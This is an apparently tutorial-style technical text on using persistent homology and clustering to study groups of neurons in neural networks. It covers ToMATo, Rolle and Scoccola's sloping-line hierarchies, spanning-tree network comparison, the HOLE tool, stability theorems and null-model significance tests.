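ToMATo, a 2013 algorithm by Frédéric Chazal and colleagues, starts with an estimate of the density at each point and a graph that links nearby points. It visits the points from densest to sparsest. A point with no denser neighbour starts a new peak, and any other point joins the peak of its densest neighbour. When two peaks meet, ToMATo calculates the prominence of the lower one, which is its peak density minus the density at the meeting point. If the prominence is below a cutoff τ, ToMATo merges the lower peak into the higher one.

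Prominence means the same thing for mountains: how far one must descend from a summit before climbing to a higher one. Prominence is also the peak's persistence under the elder rule, with density in place of distance.

If a neuron's density is the number of neurons within 0.22 of it, including itself, then each of the original six has a density of 3 and G has a density of 1. When neurons up to 0.30 apart are linked, ABC and DEF meet at G, so the lower peak has a prominence of 2, and a cutoff of 1.5 keeps the groups separate. G then joins one of them, depending on how a tie between C and D is broken. ToMATo therefore puts G in a group, whereas HDBSCAN treats it as noise.

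If we count neighbours within 0.30 instead, C and D have a density of 4 and G has 3. The prominence falls to 1, and the same cutoff now merges everything. ToMATo still requires choosing a distance scale, and in this example that choice determines the result.

### Varying distance and density together

Rolle and Scoccola describe methods of both kinds as special cases of one construction. For a distance s and a density level k, it keeps the points that have at least a fraction k of all points within distance s. It then links the remaining points that are within distance t of each other and takes the connected components. Setting t equal to s leaves two parameters, s and k.

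Holding k fixed while the distance grows gives robust single linkage, a close relative of the HDBSCAN hierarchy. Holding the distance fixed while k falls gives a density-based hierarchy like ToMATo's. Rolle and Scoccola point out that neither hierarchy is stable, because a small change in the data or the fixed parameter can change it abruptly. They recommend varying both parameters along a sloping line, so that the distance grows as k falls. A cluster's persistence is then how far k falls between its appearance and its merge with an older cluster. They prove that hierarchies built this way change only slightly when the data or the line changes slightly.

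Along the line k = 0.6 − s, the neuron group DEF appears at k = 0.40 without G and lasts until k reaches 0, so its persistence is 0.40. When G is included, three of the seven neurons, counting G itself, are within 0.25 of G. That is more than the fraction of 0.35 required at that distance, so G enters as soon as s passes 0.25, connects the groups, and cuts the persistence of DEF to 0.05. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because one neuron in seven is a large change to the data.

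None of the three methods can do much about the merge at 0.25 here, because G has about as many close neighbours as the neurons in the groups. They can do more when the groups are larger. Suppose each group has ten neurons, all 0.20 from one another, and the groups are 0.70 apart. G is 0.25 from one neuron in each group and 0.40 from the rest. Under single linkage, the groups form at 0.20 and merge at 0.25, much as before. HDBSCAN with minPts at 5 gives G a core distance of 0.40, so the merge moves to 0.40. In ToMATo, with the radius of 0.22, the peaks have a density of 10 and a prominence of 9. On the sloping line, G does not enter until s reaches 0.40, and the groups last from k = 0.40 to k = 0.20.

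These methods keep groups separate when the bridge between them is sparser than the groups themselves. If a layer contains many neurons like G, close to one another, the bridge is dense and all of these methods merge the groups, which may well be the right result.

Rolle and Scoccola tested their approach on points in a plane, not on neurons. The first dataset had 500 points from three round clusters of unequal size, and they tried 1,000 settings for each of several families of lines. When they held the density level or the distance fixed, the persistence of the clusters jumped at certain settings. Lines with a slight slope gave nearly the same results without the jumps. The second dataset had 2,309 points and was designed by the developers of an HDBSCAN program to defeat ordinary clustering methods. Every family of lines gave six prominent clusters over a wide range of settings. The sloping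 lines were the only ones for which Rolle and Scoccola could prove that results between the tested settings were similar, and 50 settings were enough for this.

This is a good argument for using the sloping line by default when the analyst is unsure of the settings. The analyst still has to choose where the line starts and ends and how much persistence to require, though a wide gap between long and short bars makes the persistence cutoff easier to choose.

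### Comparing whole networks by their spanning trees

Songdechakraiwut and Wu use the spanning tree to compare networks. They keep a link between two neurons when their absolute correlation exceeds a threshold ε, and they raise ε from 0 to 1. This is the same as lowering the distance threshold 1 − ε, so it reverses the order of the H0 procedure, and a merge at distance 0.60 becomes a split at correlation 0.40. In the six-neuron example, they would record component births at 0.40, 0.80, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90. These are the edge weights of the maximum spanning tree of correlations, which contains the same links as the minimum spanning tree of distances.

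They also count cycles. Each of the ten links outside the tree closes a cycle, which dies when ε passes that link's correlation. They don't fill in triangles, so A, B and C form a cycle here. A Vietoris-Rips complex would fill the triangle as soon as its last side appeared. Sorting n links takes on the order of n log n steps. In their timing test, comparing two networks with thousands of neurons and millions of links took about one second, while methods based on Vietoris-Rips loops were limited to a few hundred neurons.

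Together, the two lists contain every correlation in the network but not which neurons each one links, so they can be used to compare separately trained networks. To measure the distance between two networks with the same number of neurons, Songdechakraiwut and Wu sort each list, match the values in order and add up the squared differences.

The first experiment used 80 networks for each of three image datasets. Twenty were trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training; twenty with dropout, which switches off random neurons; twenty with a penalty on large weights; and twenty with none of these. Each set of 80 was then sorted into four groups by the networks' correlations alone. In the second, each network was shown images of one class at a time, which gave 200 sets of correlations for each training method, and these were sorted into ten groups.

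Both experiments used purity as the score, meaning the share of items that belong to the most common class in their group. The table compares the paper's method with the best of five competing methods that use Vietoris-Rips loops, and with a method that compares correlations neuron by neuron. The image-class rows are for networks trained without any of the three regularisation techniques.

| Images | Groups sought | Spanning-tree method | Best loop-based rival | Neuron by neuron |
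|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | training method | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Clothing | training method | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Colour photographs | training method | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Handwritten digits | image class | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Clothing | image class | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Colour photographs | image class | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Pairwise comparisons were easier. The method separated networks with batch normalisation from the unregularised ones perfectly on all three datasets, and those with dropout almost perfectly. For the weight penalty, purity ranged from 0.80 to 1.00. Training methods affect the correlations between neurons. The neuron-by-neuron method does badly because neurons with the same number in separately trained networks don't correspond to each other.

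For image class, the spanning-tree method had purity scores between 0.46 and 0.57 across all the training methods. Songdechakraiwut and Wu compare this with an expected 0.1 for random clustering, but ten random groups of twenty would score about 0.2, because purity counts only the most common class in each group. The results are therefore weaker than they look, though still much better than chance. The method's main advantage over its rivals is speed, since at least one of them beat it in four of the six rows.

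The experiments also don't show that topology is responsible for the results. The two lists contain the correlations, sorted and divided by whether they belong to the tree, and none of the competing methods used the sorted correlations undivided. If dropout lowered every correlation by the same amount, the method would detect the change even if the neurons still formed the same groups. Because the lists don't identify the neurons, high purity is not evidence for any particular neuron cluster.

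### Following clusters of images through a network

HOLE, the tool by Athreya and Rosen, uses the same names but applies them to inputs. Its main experiment uses a vision transformer, an image network that divides a picture into patches, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. HOLE compares 200 test images, twenty from each class, by the cosine distance between their activations in a layer. It computes H0 by union-find, then looks for the threshold at which the components best match the classes.

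The match depends on two scores. Purity is defined as above. Homogeneity is the share of images in the largest component of their own class, so it drops when a class breaks into pieces. If every image is its own component, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.05. If all the images are in one component, purity is 0.1 and homogeneity is 1. HOLE uses the threshold that maximises 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity.

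In the first seven of the network's twelve layers, homogeneity at the chosen threshold stayed between 0.05 and 0.07, and the 200 images formed at least 194 components. Homogeneity then rose to 0.23 in the tenth layer, 0.77 in the eleventh and 0.87 in the twelfth, where there were 33 components. Purity never fell below 0.95. The network therefore brings the images of each class together mostly in its last two layers.

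The fragmentation in the early layers is partly due to the weights in the score. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, leaving every image separate scores 0.715 and merging them all scores 0.37. With equal weights, the scores would be 0.525 and 0.55, so HOLE would select one big component over 200 separate images. These layers don't separate the classes under either weighting, but the number of components depends on the weights, so it isn't a property of the network.

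When Athreya and Rosen added mild random noise to the images, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 91.5%. When they turned 10% of the pixels black or white, it fell to 62.0%. Their diagrams showed the classes merging at smaller thresholds than with the original images. In a second test, with a standard set of corrupted images, they concluded that classes break apart instead of mixing, which seems to contradict the first result. Under the strongest random noise, the number of components in the last layer rose from 33 to 128 and homogeneity fell from 0.87 to 0.37, while purity stayed at 0.95.

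Both descriptions are probably right. Noise spreads each class out, so its points join into one cluster at a larger threshold. It also brings the classes closer together, so they merge at a smaller one. Each class therefore lasts as a separate, complete cluster over a shorter range of thresholds. HOLE's score penalizes mixing classes more than splitting them, so the threshold it selects drops below the first big merges, where each class is still in pieces. At a larger fixed threshold, the same images would form a few mixed components.

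Homogeneity tends to fall as accuracy falls, but not consistently. The strongest fog and the strongest motion blur both gave 94 components and a homogeneity of just over 0.5, with accuracies of 75.8% and 81.8% respectively. Athreya and Rosen suggest that homogeneity can reveal damage without a measurement of accuracy, but calculating it requires the correct class of every image, and anyone who has those labels can measure accuracy directly.

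Compression had a smaller effect. Storing the network's weights as 8-bit integers lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 94.0%, and homogeneity from 0.71 to 0.61 in the eleventh layer and from 0.85 to 0.80 in the twelfth. Athreya and Rosen conclude that compression does damage that can't be seen in the accuracy. The evidence for this is thin, because their two measurements of the uncompressed network's eleventh layer, each an average over three samples of images, were 0.77 and 0.71. That difference between samples is more than half the eleventh-layer drop they attribute to compression.

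The number of components also depends on which images are sampled. Over ten different samples of 200 images, the last layer had between 18 and 52 components. After HOLE hid the smallest ones, nine or ten remained each time, close to the true number of classes. In a separate test, the count rose from 23 with 250 images to 464 with 2,000, although accuracy hardly changed. Most of the extra components were probably single images far from the rest of their class. The main groups are fairly consistent across samples, but only after HOLE hides components below a minimum size, which the analyst must also choose.

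## What the stability theorems guarantee about a cluster

HOLE's component counts vary between samples of images, partly because the count at a given threshold can jump when a single distance crosses that threshold. A barcode changes more gradually, and several theorems limit how far its bars can move when the distances change by a known amount. An analyst who knows how accurate her distances are can therefore work out which merges to trust.

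### The bottleneck distance

To measure how far apart two barcodes are, we choose a matching, which pairs bars from one with bars from the other and may leave some unpaired. We score each pair by the difference in birth or in death, whichever is larger. We score an unpaired bar by half its length, because its two ends would each have to move that far to meet. (In a persistence diagram, its point moves to the diagonal, where birth equals death.) The matching's score is the largest of these scores, and the bottleneck distance d_B is the lowest score of any matching.

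In the six-neuron example, adding neuron G replaced the death at 0.60 with two deaths at 0.25. Pairing the bar of length 0.60 with one of the new bars would give a distance of 0.35. Leaving it unpaired gives 0.30, and the two new bars, also unpaired, give 0.125 each. The other bars don't change, so the bottleneck distance is 0.30.

### From landscapes to neurons

Cohen-Steiner and colleagues proved their theorem for functions, such as the height of the ground at each point of a landscape. As water rises, pools appear in the valleys and merge at the passes, and H0 records when each pool appears and merges. If f and g are two height maps of the same landscape, with persistence diagrams D(f) and D(g), then

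d_B(D(f), D(g)) ≤ max |f − g|.

If the maps never differ by more than a metre, no bar end moves by more than a metre in the best matching. A jagged map may have hundreds of small pools that a smooth map lacks, but the bars for those pools are all short. Cohen-Steiner and colleagues published the journal version of this result in 2007.

To apply the stability theorem to neurons, we assign each set of neurons the largest distance between any two of its members. This is the threshold at which the set enters the Vietoris-Rips complex. If no pairwise distance changes by more than e, none of these thresholds does either, so no endpoint of a bar moves by more than e under the best matching.

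Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, give a version that can also compare point clouds of different sizes. Pair up the points of the two clouds so that each point has at least one partner. The distortion of this pairing is the largest difference between a distance in one cloud and the corresponding distance in the other. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance d_GH is half the smallest distortion that any pairing achieves, and the theorem is

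d_B ≤ 2 d_GH.

When the analyst measures the same neurons twice, she can pair each neuron with itself. The distortion is then e, and the theorem gives the same bound as before. Chazal and colleagues also point out that their proof does not use the triangle inequality, so the result holds for 1 − |ρ|.

A bar longer than 2e must have a counterpart in the other barcode, because otherwise the bottleneck distance between the barcodes would exceed e. Shorter bars may disappear, and new bars up to 2e long may appear.

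For H0, the merging procedure gives a short proof. Any link of length at most t in the old table of distances has length at most t + e in the new one. At threshold t + e, the new table therefore has every link that the old table had at t, and at least as many merges have taken place. So the kth merge comes at most e later in the new table than in the old one, for every k. Swapping the two tables shows that it also comes at most e earlier. If we match the deaths in order, the two deaths in each pair therefore differ by at most e.

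### Estimating the error for 100 neurons

The theorems don't give a value for e. Suppose the six neurons belong to a layer of 100, the other 94 are at least 0.70 from them, and the analyst has computed the distances 1 − |ρ| from 10,000 independent inputs. She wants to know how much these distances could differ from those she would get with unlimited inputs.

A hundred neurons have 4,950 pairwise correlations. Fisher's transformation,

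z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

turns a measured correlation r into a number whose error is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3) for n inputs. This is about 0.01 here. To be 95% confident about all the correlations at once, she can divide the 5% chance of error equally among the 4,950 pairs. Each pair then gets a margin of 4.415 standard deviations, or 0.044. A correlation never changes by more than its z does, and taking absolute values can't increase the error, so 0.044 is a valid e for every distance.

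The merge at 0.60 therefore has a true value between 0.556 and 0.644. The other deaths in the example also move by at most 0.044, so a gap must remain between the merges at 0.20 and 0.60.

This single margin is wider than necessary for strong correlations, whose errors are smaller. Converting each margin back from z gives a range of 0.092 to 0.109 for the distance of 0.10 between A and B, and 0.564 to 0.638 for the distance of 0.60 between C and D. The analyst can build the merge tree twice, once with every distance at the bottom of its range and once with every distance at the top. In single linkage, shrinking distances never increases the distance at which two neurons merge, so each true merge distance lies between its values in the two trees.

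The number of inputs affects e much more than the number of neurons does. With 1,000 inputs, e rises to 0.14. With 10,000 inputs and 4,096 neurons (more than eight million pairs), e is still only 0.058.

Real activations fit these assumptions badly. Fisher's formula is for normally distributed data, but many neurons, and nearly all SAE features, are zero on most inputs. Suppose 100 unrelated features each fire on exactly 100 of the 10,000 inputs, and we record only whether they fire. Two features share one input on average, and if they share six or more, their correlation exceeds 0.044. This happens to about one pair in 2,000, so two or three of the 4,950 pairs would typically exceed a bound that should hold for all of them 95% of the time. The errors in this example are small, but a few inputs that cause extreme activations can make them very large, as the corrupted photograph did earlier.

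Tokens from the same document are also not independent. If 10,000 tokens carry only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, the right margin is 0.14.

A bootstrap is a better way to estimate e. The analyst draws a new set of inputs at random from her own, with replacement, recomputes all the distances, and records the largest change in any distance. She repeats this many times and takes the 95th percentile of these largest changes as her estimate of e. This method keeps the zeros and the extreme activations, and if she draws whole documents instead of tokens, it also keeps the dependence within each document. It can't account for kinds of input missing from her sample.

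### When many bars move a little

The bottleneck distance depends only on the worst pair in the matching. It is 0.04 whether one of a layer's 99 finite H0 bars changes by 0.04 or all 99 do.

For p ≥ 1, the Wasserstein distance W_p raises each movement to the power p, adds the results, and takes the p-th root, using the matching that makes this total smallest. In the first case above, W₁ and W₂ are both 0.04. In the second, W₁ is 3.96 and W₂ is 0.40. As p grows, the largest movement dominates more, and W_p approaches the bottleneck distance. The attribution score TAD uses W₁, so many small shifts among the tokens can give a log entry a high score.

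Skraba and Turner (2020), in *Wasserstein Stability for Persistence Diagrams*, prove a matching theorem for filtrations of a fixed finite complex:

W_p(D(f), D(g)) ≤ (Σ |f(σ) − g(σ)|^p)^(1/p).

The sum is over every piece σ of the complex, and f(σ) and g(σ) are the thresholds at which σ enters the two filtrations. The proof changes f gradually into g. As long as the pieces keep the same order, each bar end belongs to a particular piece and moves exactly as far as that piece's threshold. The order changes only a finite number of times, so the proof can add up the movements between changes.

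The Wasserstein theorem is most useful when only a few distances change. H0 depends only on the links, so with p = 1 the bars' total movement can't exceed the total change in the pairwise distances. If one distance changes by 0.50 and the other 4,949 stay the same, the bottleneck theorem allows all 99 bars to move by 0.50 each, while the Wasserstein theorem limits their total movement to 0.50. But if every distance changes by 0.04, the Wasserstein bound is 198, which is useless because the H0 proof already limits the total to 3.96. The bounds for loops are weaker because they also count triangles, and each link among 100 neurons belongs to 98 triangles.

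For points in a plane, Skraba and Turner show that moving one point affects at most six ends of H0 bars. Their limit grows exponentially with the dimension, and a neuron's activation profile has one dimension for each input, so with 10,000 inputs the limit is far larger than the number of bars. For loops, they show that no limit exists in three or more dimensions. Their counterexample places many thin rectangles around a sphere with one point at its centre. Links to the central point close every rectangle, so moving that point changes the death of every loop.

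Skraba and Turner also warn that an older Wasserstein theorem is among the "most misunderstood and miscited results" in the field. It covers only functions that change at a limited rate, and only distances W_p where p is at least the dimension of the space. Researchers have cited it for W₁ and W₂ on high-dimensional data and for Vietoris-Rips complexes, where it doesn't apply, so claims of "Wasserstein stability" in work on activations are worth checking.

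### Single linkage is stable, but average and complete linkage are not

A barcode leaves out which neurons merge, so the merge tree needs a theorem of its own. Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, turn a merge tree into a table of distances by recording the threshold u(x, y) at which each pair of points first shares a cluster. In single linkage,

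u(x, y) = the smallest value, over all routes from x to y, of the longest link on the route.

If no distance changes by more than e, the length of the longest link on any route changes by at most e, and so does u(x, y). Carlsson and Mémoli prove more generally that the Gromov-Hausdorff distance between two single-linkage trees is never larger than the Gromov-Hausdorff distance between the datasets, even when the datasets differ in size.

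They also show that average linkage, which uses the mean distance between the members of two clusters, and complete linkage are not stable in this sense. Suppose the distances between neurons P, Q, R and S are P–Q 0.20, R–S 0.20, Q–R 0.21, P–R 0.38, Q–S 0.39 and P–S 0.58, and then only Q–R changes, falling to 0.19. The table shows when R and S first share a cluster.

| Method | Q–R at 0.21 | Q–R at 0.19 |
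|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average linkage | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Complete linkage | 0.20 | 0.58 |

When Q and R are 0.21 apart, all three methods start with the pairs PQ and RS. At 0.19, Q and R merge first. Average and complete linkage then compare S with the whole group and add P before S, so R and S do not join until the last merge. A change of 0.02 in one distance moves a merge by 0.19 in average linkage and by 0.38 in complete linkage.

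Ties cause a related problem. Carlsson and Mémoli give an example with five points for which the usual version of complete linkage produces three different trees, depending on the order in which the points are listed. For neurons, this order is arbitrary. Allowing several clusters to merge at once removes the dependence on order but not the instability.

Many analysts still prefer average or complete linkage, and *Cotorsion torsion triples and the representation theory of filtered hierarchical clustering* (2019) gives chaining as the reason. Another result by Carlsson and Mémoli shows that more data won't fix this. As the number of points sampled at random from a distribution grows, the single-linkage tree converges to the structure of the region where points can occur, regardless of how rarely they occur in parts of it. Two dense groups with a thin bridge between them end up as one component.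 The tree is stable partly because it ignores density, which is often what makes points look like a group.

### From stable bars to stable members

A barcode can stay the same while the clusters change. Suppose X, Y and Z are three tight groups of neurons, with X and Y 0.40 apart, Y and Z 0.41 apart, and X and Z 0.70 apart. If errors of 0.01 swap the first two distances, the barcode doesn't change, so the bottleneck distance is 0. But at threshold 0.405, X and Y form a cluster before the swap, and Y and Z form one after it. Cohen-Steiner and colleagues note a similar problem for functions. The birth and death values in a diagram are stable, but the points in the function's domain that produce each pair can change abruptly.

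Morozov, Beketayev and Weber, in *Interleaving Distance between Merge Trees*, compare whole trees. Their distance is, roughly, the smallest shift in the threshold that lets each tree fit into the other, and they prove that it is never smaller than the bottleneck distance between the barcodes. *Analysing Multiscale Clusterings with Persistent Homology* (2023) puts the corresponding results for single linkage in one line:

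½ d_B ≤ d_GH(trees) ≤ d_GH(data).

So a small change in the data causes only a small change in the tree, which causes only a small change in the bars. The reverse doesn't hold, since the two groups of three neurons in the earlier example had the same barcode as the chain of five with one isolated neuron, but a different tree.

The bound on u does guarantee a cluster's members if the cluster lasts long enough. Suppose a group's members are all connected at threshold a, the group merges with other neurons at b, and no distance is wrong by more than e. Under the true distances, the members are all connected at threshold a + e, and no outside neuron can join them below threshold b − e. So if b − a is greater than 2e, the true tree contains a cluster with exactly these members at every threshold from a + e up to b − e.

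ABC is complete at 0.15 and merges at 0.60. With e at 0.044, ABC is a true cluster from 0.194 to 0.556. The pair AB lasts only from 0.10 to 0.15, which is less than 2e, so this margin doesn't guarantee that AB is a true cluster. The separate margins for each distance do guarantee it, because under them A and B merge by 0.109 and C joins no earlier than 0.138.

Conversely, any true cluster with a lifetime above 0.088 must appear in the measured tree with the same members, so the analyst knows she hasn't missed one.

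The guarantee depends on the cluster's lifetime, not on the length of a bar. If A, B and C were 0.50 from one another, their lifetime of 0.10 would be just long enough for the guarantee to hold with 10,000 inputs. With 1,000 inputs, 2e is 0.28, which is more than the lifetime, so the group could be an accident of the sample.

### Changes that the theorems don't help with

The calculation for 100 neurons assumes that the neurons stay the same and only their measured distances change, so it does not cover adding neuron G. The theorem of Chazal and colleagues can be used to compare six neurons with seven, but G must be matched with one of the original six. If we match G with C, one is 0.25 from D and the other is 0.60, so the distortion is 0.35. The bottleneck distance is 0.30, so the resulting bound of 0.35 is correct, but it is too large to guarantee that the gap between the two groups remains.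 The same problem arises when the analyst adds a few neurons to her selection or lowers the minimum firing rate.

A different distance formula can also make e large without affecting the clusters. Switching from 1 − |ρ| to √(1 − ρ²) changes some distances by as much as 0.41, so the theorem allows every merge to move by up to 0.41, but the groups stay the same.

Between two layers or two training runs, the analyst doesn't know which distances to compare. She could search for the pairing of neurons with the smallest distortion and use its distortion to bound the difference between the barcodes, but this only measures how similar the two networks are. No stability theorem limits how much retraining can change the distances, so whether a cluster survives retraining has to be tested experimentally.

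A stable result can also be uninformative. A program that reports "one cluster" for every network is perfectly stable. A more realistic example is a layer in which every neuron responds strongly to brightness. Single linkage will put all of these neurons in one component at a small threshold for almost any large sample of photographs. The large cluster of driving features at a cutoff of 0.20 would probably reappear under resampling too.

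## Testing a persistent structure against chance

When there are few inputs, some unrelated neurons have similar activations by chance, and they also form clusters that last. Among 100 neurons with independent, normally distributed activations on 64 inputs, the closest pair typically joins at about 0.55 under the distance 1 − |ρ|. A third neuron typically joins the pair at about 0.64, so the pair lasts as a cluster over a range of 0.09. Chance clusters can last longer when there are more candidates. A layer of 1,000 such neurons has about a hundred times as many pairs, and its closest pair typically lasts from 0.45 to 0.57, a range of 0.12.

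The H0 bars are even more misleading, because unrelated neurons stay separate for longer and so produce longer bars. In the layer of 100 unrelated neurons, the deaths range from about 0.55 to 0.75, whereas four of the five deaths in the six-neuron example were at most 0.20. The quantity to test is therefore a group's lifetime rather than the length of an H0 bar.

*An Introduction to Topological Data Analysis*, a guide for data scientists, points out that persistent homology by itself does not account for randomness in the data, so the analyst has to add a statistical test.

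### Confidence sets for a persistence diagram

Fasy, Lecci and colleagues (2014), in *Confidence Sets for Persistence Diagrams*, treat the points as a random sample from an unknown shape, such as a circle. They estimate how far the sample's diagram could be from the diagram of the shape itself. Their thresholds are the radii of balls that grow around the points, and their simplest method has four steps:

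1. Draw many random subsamples, each much smaller than the full sample.
2. For each subsample, find the point of the full sample that is furthest from it, and record that distance.
3. Find the value that only 5% of these distances exceed, and double it. Call the result c.
4. Keep the features whose death exceeds their birth by more than 2c.

On a persistence diagram, the rejected features lie in a band of width √2·c along the diagonal. If 5% of the recorded distances exceed 0.1, for example, c is 0.2 and a loop must last more than 0.4 to fall outside the band. A feature inside the band may have a true lifetime of zero, just as a treatment may have no effect if the confidence interval from its medical trial includes zero.

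The method needs only the sample's diagram. By the stability theorem, the bottleneck distance between that diagram and the shape's is at most the largest gap between the sample and the shape, so it is enough to estimate that gap. The doubling in step 3 is needed because the shape is unknown. The gap between a subsample and the shape is at most the gap between the subsample and the full sample plus the gap between the full sample and the shape. For a large sample and small subsamples, the second gap is almost certainly no larger than the first, so twice the first gap almost certainly covers both.

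With 500 points from a circle, the method correctly kept one component and one loop. With 1,000 points from two joined circles, like a pair of glasses, it kept both loops. It also found the loop in a circle with one sparsely covered stretch. When Fasy and colleagues added a few outliers to the evenly sampled circle and to the glasses, the method no longer found any significant loops, because most small subsamples miss any given outlier. If an outlier is 0.5 from every other point, c is at least 1, so a loop has to last more than 2 to count as significant, but the loop in a circle of radius 1 lasts at most 1.

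Their proof also assumes that the shape is smooth and has no edges, that its dimension is known, and that the points are independent draws from it. These assumptions fit neurons poorly, because the 100 neurons of a layer are usually all the neurons it has, not a sample from a larger shape. The inputs are the random part, so e, the margin of error for the distances, should replace c, and the earlier rule of trusting clusters that last longer than 2e should replace the band.

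The same rule would be useless for H0 bars. If all 100 neurons in the earlier calculation with 10,000 inputs were unrelated, the layer would have 99 finite H0 bars longer than about 0.95. All of them would be far outside the band, which would make them significant evidence that the neurons are separate.

Akai, Hirayama and Murase (2021) applied these confidence sets to neural networks in *Experimental stability analysis of neural networks in classification problems with confidence sets*. They studied the stability of classification networks, not whether a particular group of neurons is real.

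### A universal law for noise

A confidence set has one width for the whole diagram, which Bobrowski and Skraba (2022) criticise as coarse in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*. They propose a separate p-value for each loop. A p-value is the probability that noise alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

They measure a loop by the ratio of its death to its birth, π = death/birth, instead of the difference. The ratio doesn't change when all distances double. It also stays low for a loop that a few far-flung outliers happen to form, since such a loop is born late. They then compute

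ℓ = A · ln ln π + B,  p = exp(−e^ℓ).

For a Vietoris-Rips complex, A is 1. B is whatever number makes the average of ℓ over the diagram equal to −0.577, the average of the distribution they propose (a left-skewed Gumbel distribution). With A = 1, the two formulas reduce to

p = exp(−0.56 · ln π / g),

where g is the geometric mean of ln π over all the loops in the diagram. A loop is significant if its ln π is large compared with what is typical in the same diagram.

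Suppose g is 0.1, so a typical loop dies at about 1.1 times its birth value. The loop in the square from the first example lasts from 1 to 1.41, which gives p = 0.14. In a diagram with 1,000 loops, a loop would need to die at about 5.8 times its birth value to remain significant after correcting for the number of loops.

The law seems not to depend on where the points come from. Bobrowski and Skraba sampled between 10,000 and a million points from boxes, spheres, a Klein bottle, heavy-tailed distributions, random walks, patches of photographs and a speech recording. The values of ℓ followed nearly the same curve in all cases except slightly disturbed grids and a process whose points repel one another. In both exceptions, the points are spaced too evenly for dense clumps to form.

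The test can also reject a long-lived loop. A ring with a strip cut out of it has no hole, but 1,000 points scattered over it often produce one long-lived loop, which forms late, when the threshold reaches the width of the cut. On a ring with an outer radius of 1, the test wrongly accepted this loop as a real hole when the cut was narrower, but rejected it once the cut was about 0.15 wide.

The law has a lot of experimental support, but it is still a conjecture. It also cannot be used for H0, because every component is born at threshold 0 and every ratio would have a zero in the denominator. Bobrowski and Skraba therefore exclude components from the start.

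Nobody has proposed or tested the law for the ratio of a cluster's two thresholds. That ratio also depends on the distance formula. Under 1 − |ρ|, the group ABC was complete at 0.15 and merged at 0.60, a ratio of 4, but under √(1 − ρ²) its ratio is 1.74. For loops, replacing 1 − |ρ| with √(1 − |ρ|) halves every ln π and also halves g, so p stays the same, but replacing it with √(1 − ρ²) changes p.

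Even for loops, the conditions in a layer of neurons differ greatly from those in the experiments. A few hundred neurons may form only a few dozen loops, a small sample for estimating g, and any real loops among them distort the estimate.

### Null models for neurons

The most flexible test replaces theory with simulation. The analyst picks one number to test, such as the longest lifetime of any group of at least three neurons. She creates N artificial tables of activations that lack the structure in question, and repeats the whole analysis on each one. If r of them give a result at least as large as the real one, then

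p = (r + 1)/(N + 1).

The added 1 counts the real table as one of the possible outcomes, so p is never zero. With 100 artificial tables, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

The test result depends on how she makes the artificial tables. The easiest way is to shuffle each neuron's activations separately, so that each neuron keeps its own values but in a random order over the inputs. This leaves only chance correlations between neurons. With 100 neurons and 10,000 inputs, the largest would be about 0.04, and accidental clusters would last about 0.01. Clusters in almost any trained network last longer than that, because its neurons all respond to the same inputs and many of them share something, if only a response to brightness. A low p-value here therefore shows only that some neurons are related.

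At the other extreme, she can draw normally distributed data with the same covariance as the real table. (Covariance is correlation before dividing by how much each neuron varies.) Apart from sampling error, the artificial neurons then have the same correlations as the real ones, and so the same distances, merge tree and loops. Even a real cluster therefore can't pass a test against this null model. The model is useful when the points are inputs, because their arrangement can have structure that the covariance doesn't capture.

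A random rotation is somewhere in between. It replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all the real ones. This preserves the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which measure how much the activations vary along each of a set of independent directions. If ten directions account for most of the variation in the real layer, ten directions also do in the rotated one. But the rotation changes how individual neurons line up with those directions.

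If each of 100 neurons responds to its own random mixture of the same ten signals, the closest pair would typically have a correlation of about 0.9, so the layer easily passes the test against shuffled tables. It fails against rotated tables, because they are also random mixtures of ten signals and contain pairs just as close. If the layer instead consists of ten groups of ten neurons, with correlations of 0.9 within each group and none between groups, each group lasts from a threshold of 0.10 until nearly 1. In the rotated tables, all the neurons have typically joined into one component by about 0.5, so the groups pass easily.

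Rotation also has a weakness, because it turns activations that are mostly zero into ones that are hardly ever zero. Two features that each fire once, on the same input, could therefore pass the test against rotated tables only because they fire rarely. If the analyst records only whether each feature fires, as the driving study did, she can use swaps instead. She finds one feature that fires on input 1 but not on input 2, and another that does the opposite, then swaps their values on those two inputs. After many swaps, each feature still fires on as many inputs as before, and each input still activates as many features, but the combinations are random.

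| Artificial data | What they keep | What a low p-value means |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron shuffled separately | each neuron's own activations | some neurons are related |
| Swapped firings | firing totals for each neuron and each input | neurons fire together more selectively than the totals explain |
| Random rotation | the eigenvalues of the covariance | neurons line up in a way that random mixtures don't |
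| Normal data with the same covariance | all correlations | nothing about correlation clusters, which can't pass |

Shuffling can also compare two sets of networks. Robinson and Turner (2016), in *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis*, measure how far apart the diagrams are within each of two groups. They then shuffle the group labels many times and count how often the shuffled groups are as compact as the real ones. An analyst could apply this test to the 70 clean and 70 trojaned networks from the earlier study. A low p-value would mean that the two kinds of network produce different diagrams. It wouldn't identify the neurons responsible, and Robinson and Turner know of no guarantee that the p-value will be low whenever the groups differ.

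### Testing forty clusters at once

Suppose the merge tree contains 40 clusters and the analyst tests each one at the 5% level. If all 40 are noise, two will pass on average. If the tests are also independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each cluster needs a p-value of at most 0.00125. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. She would also need at least 799 artificial tables, since 100 can't give a p-value below about 0.01.

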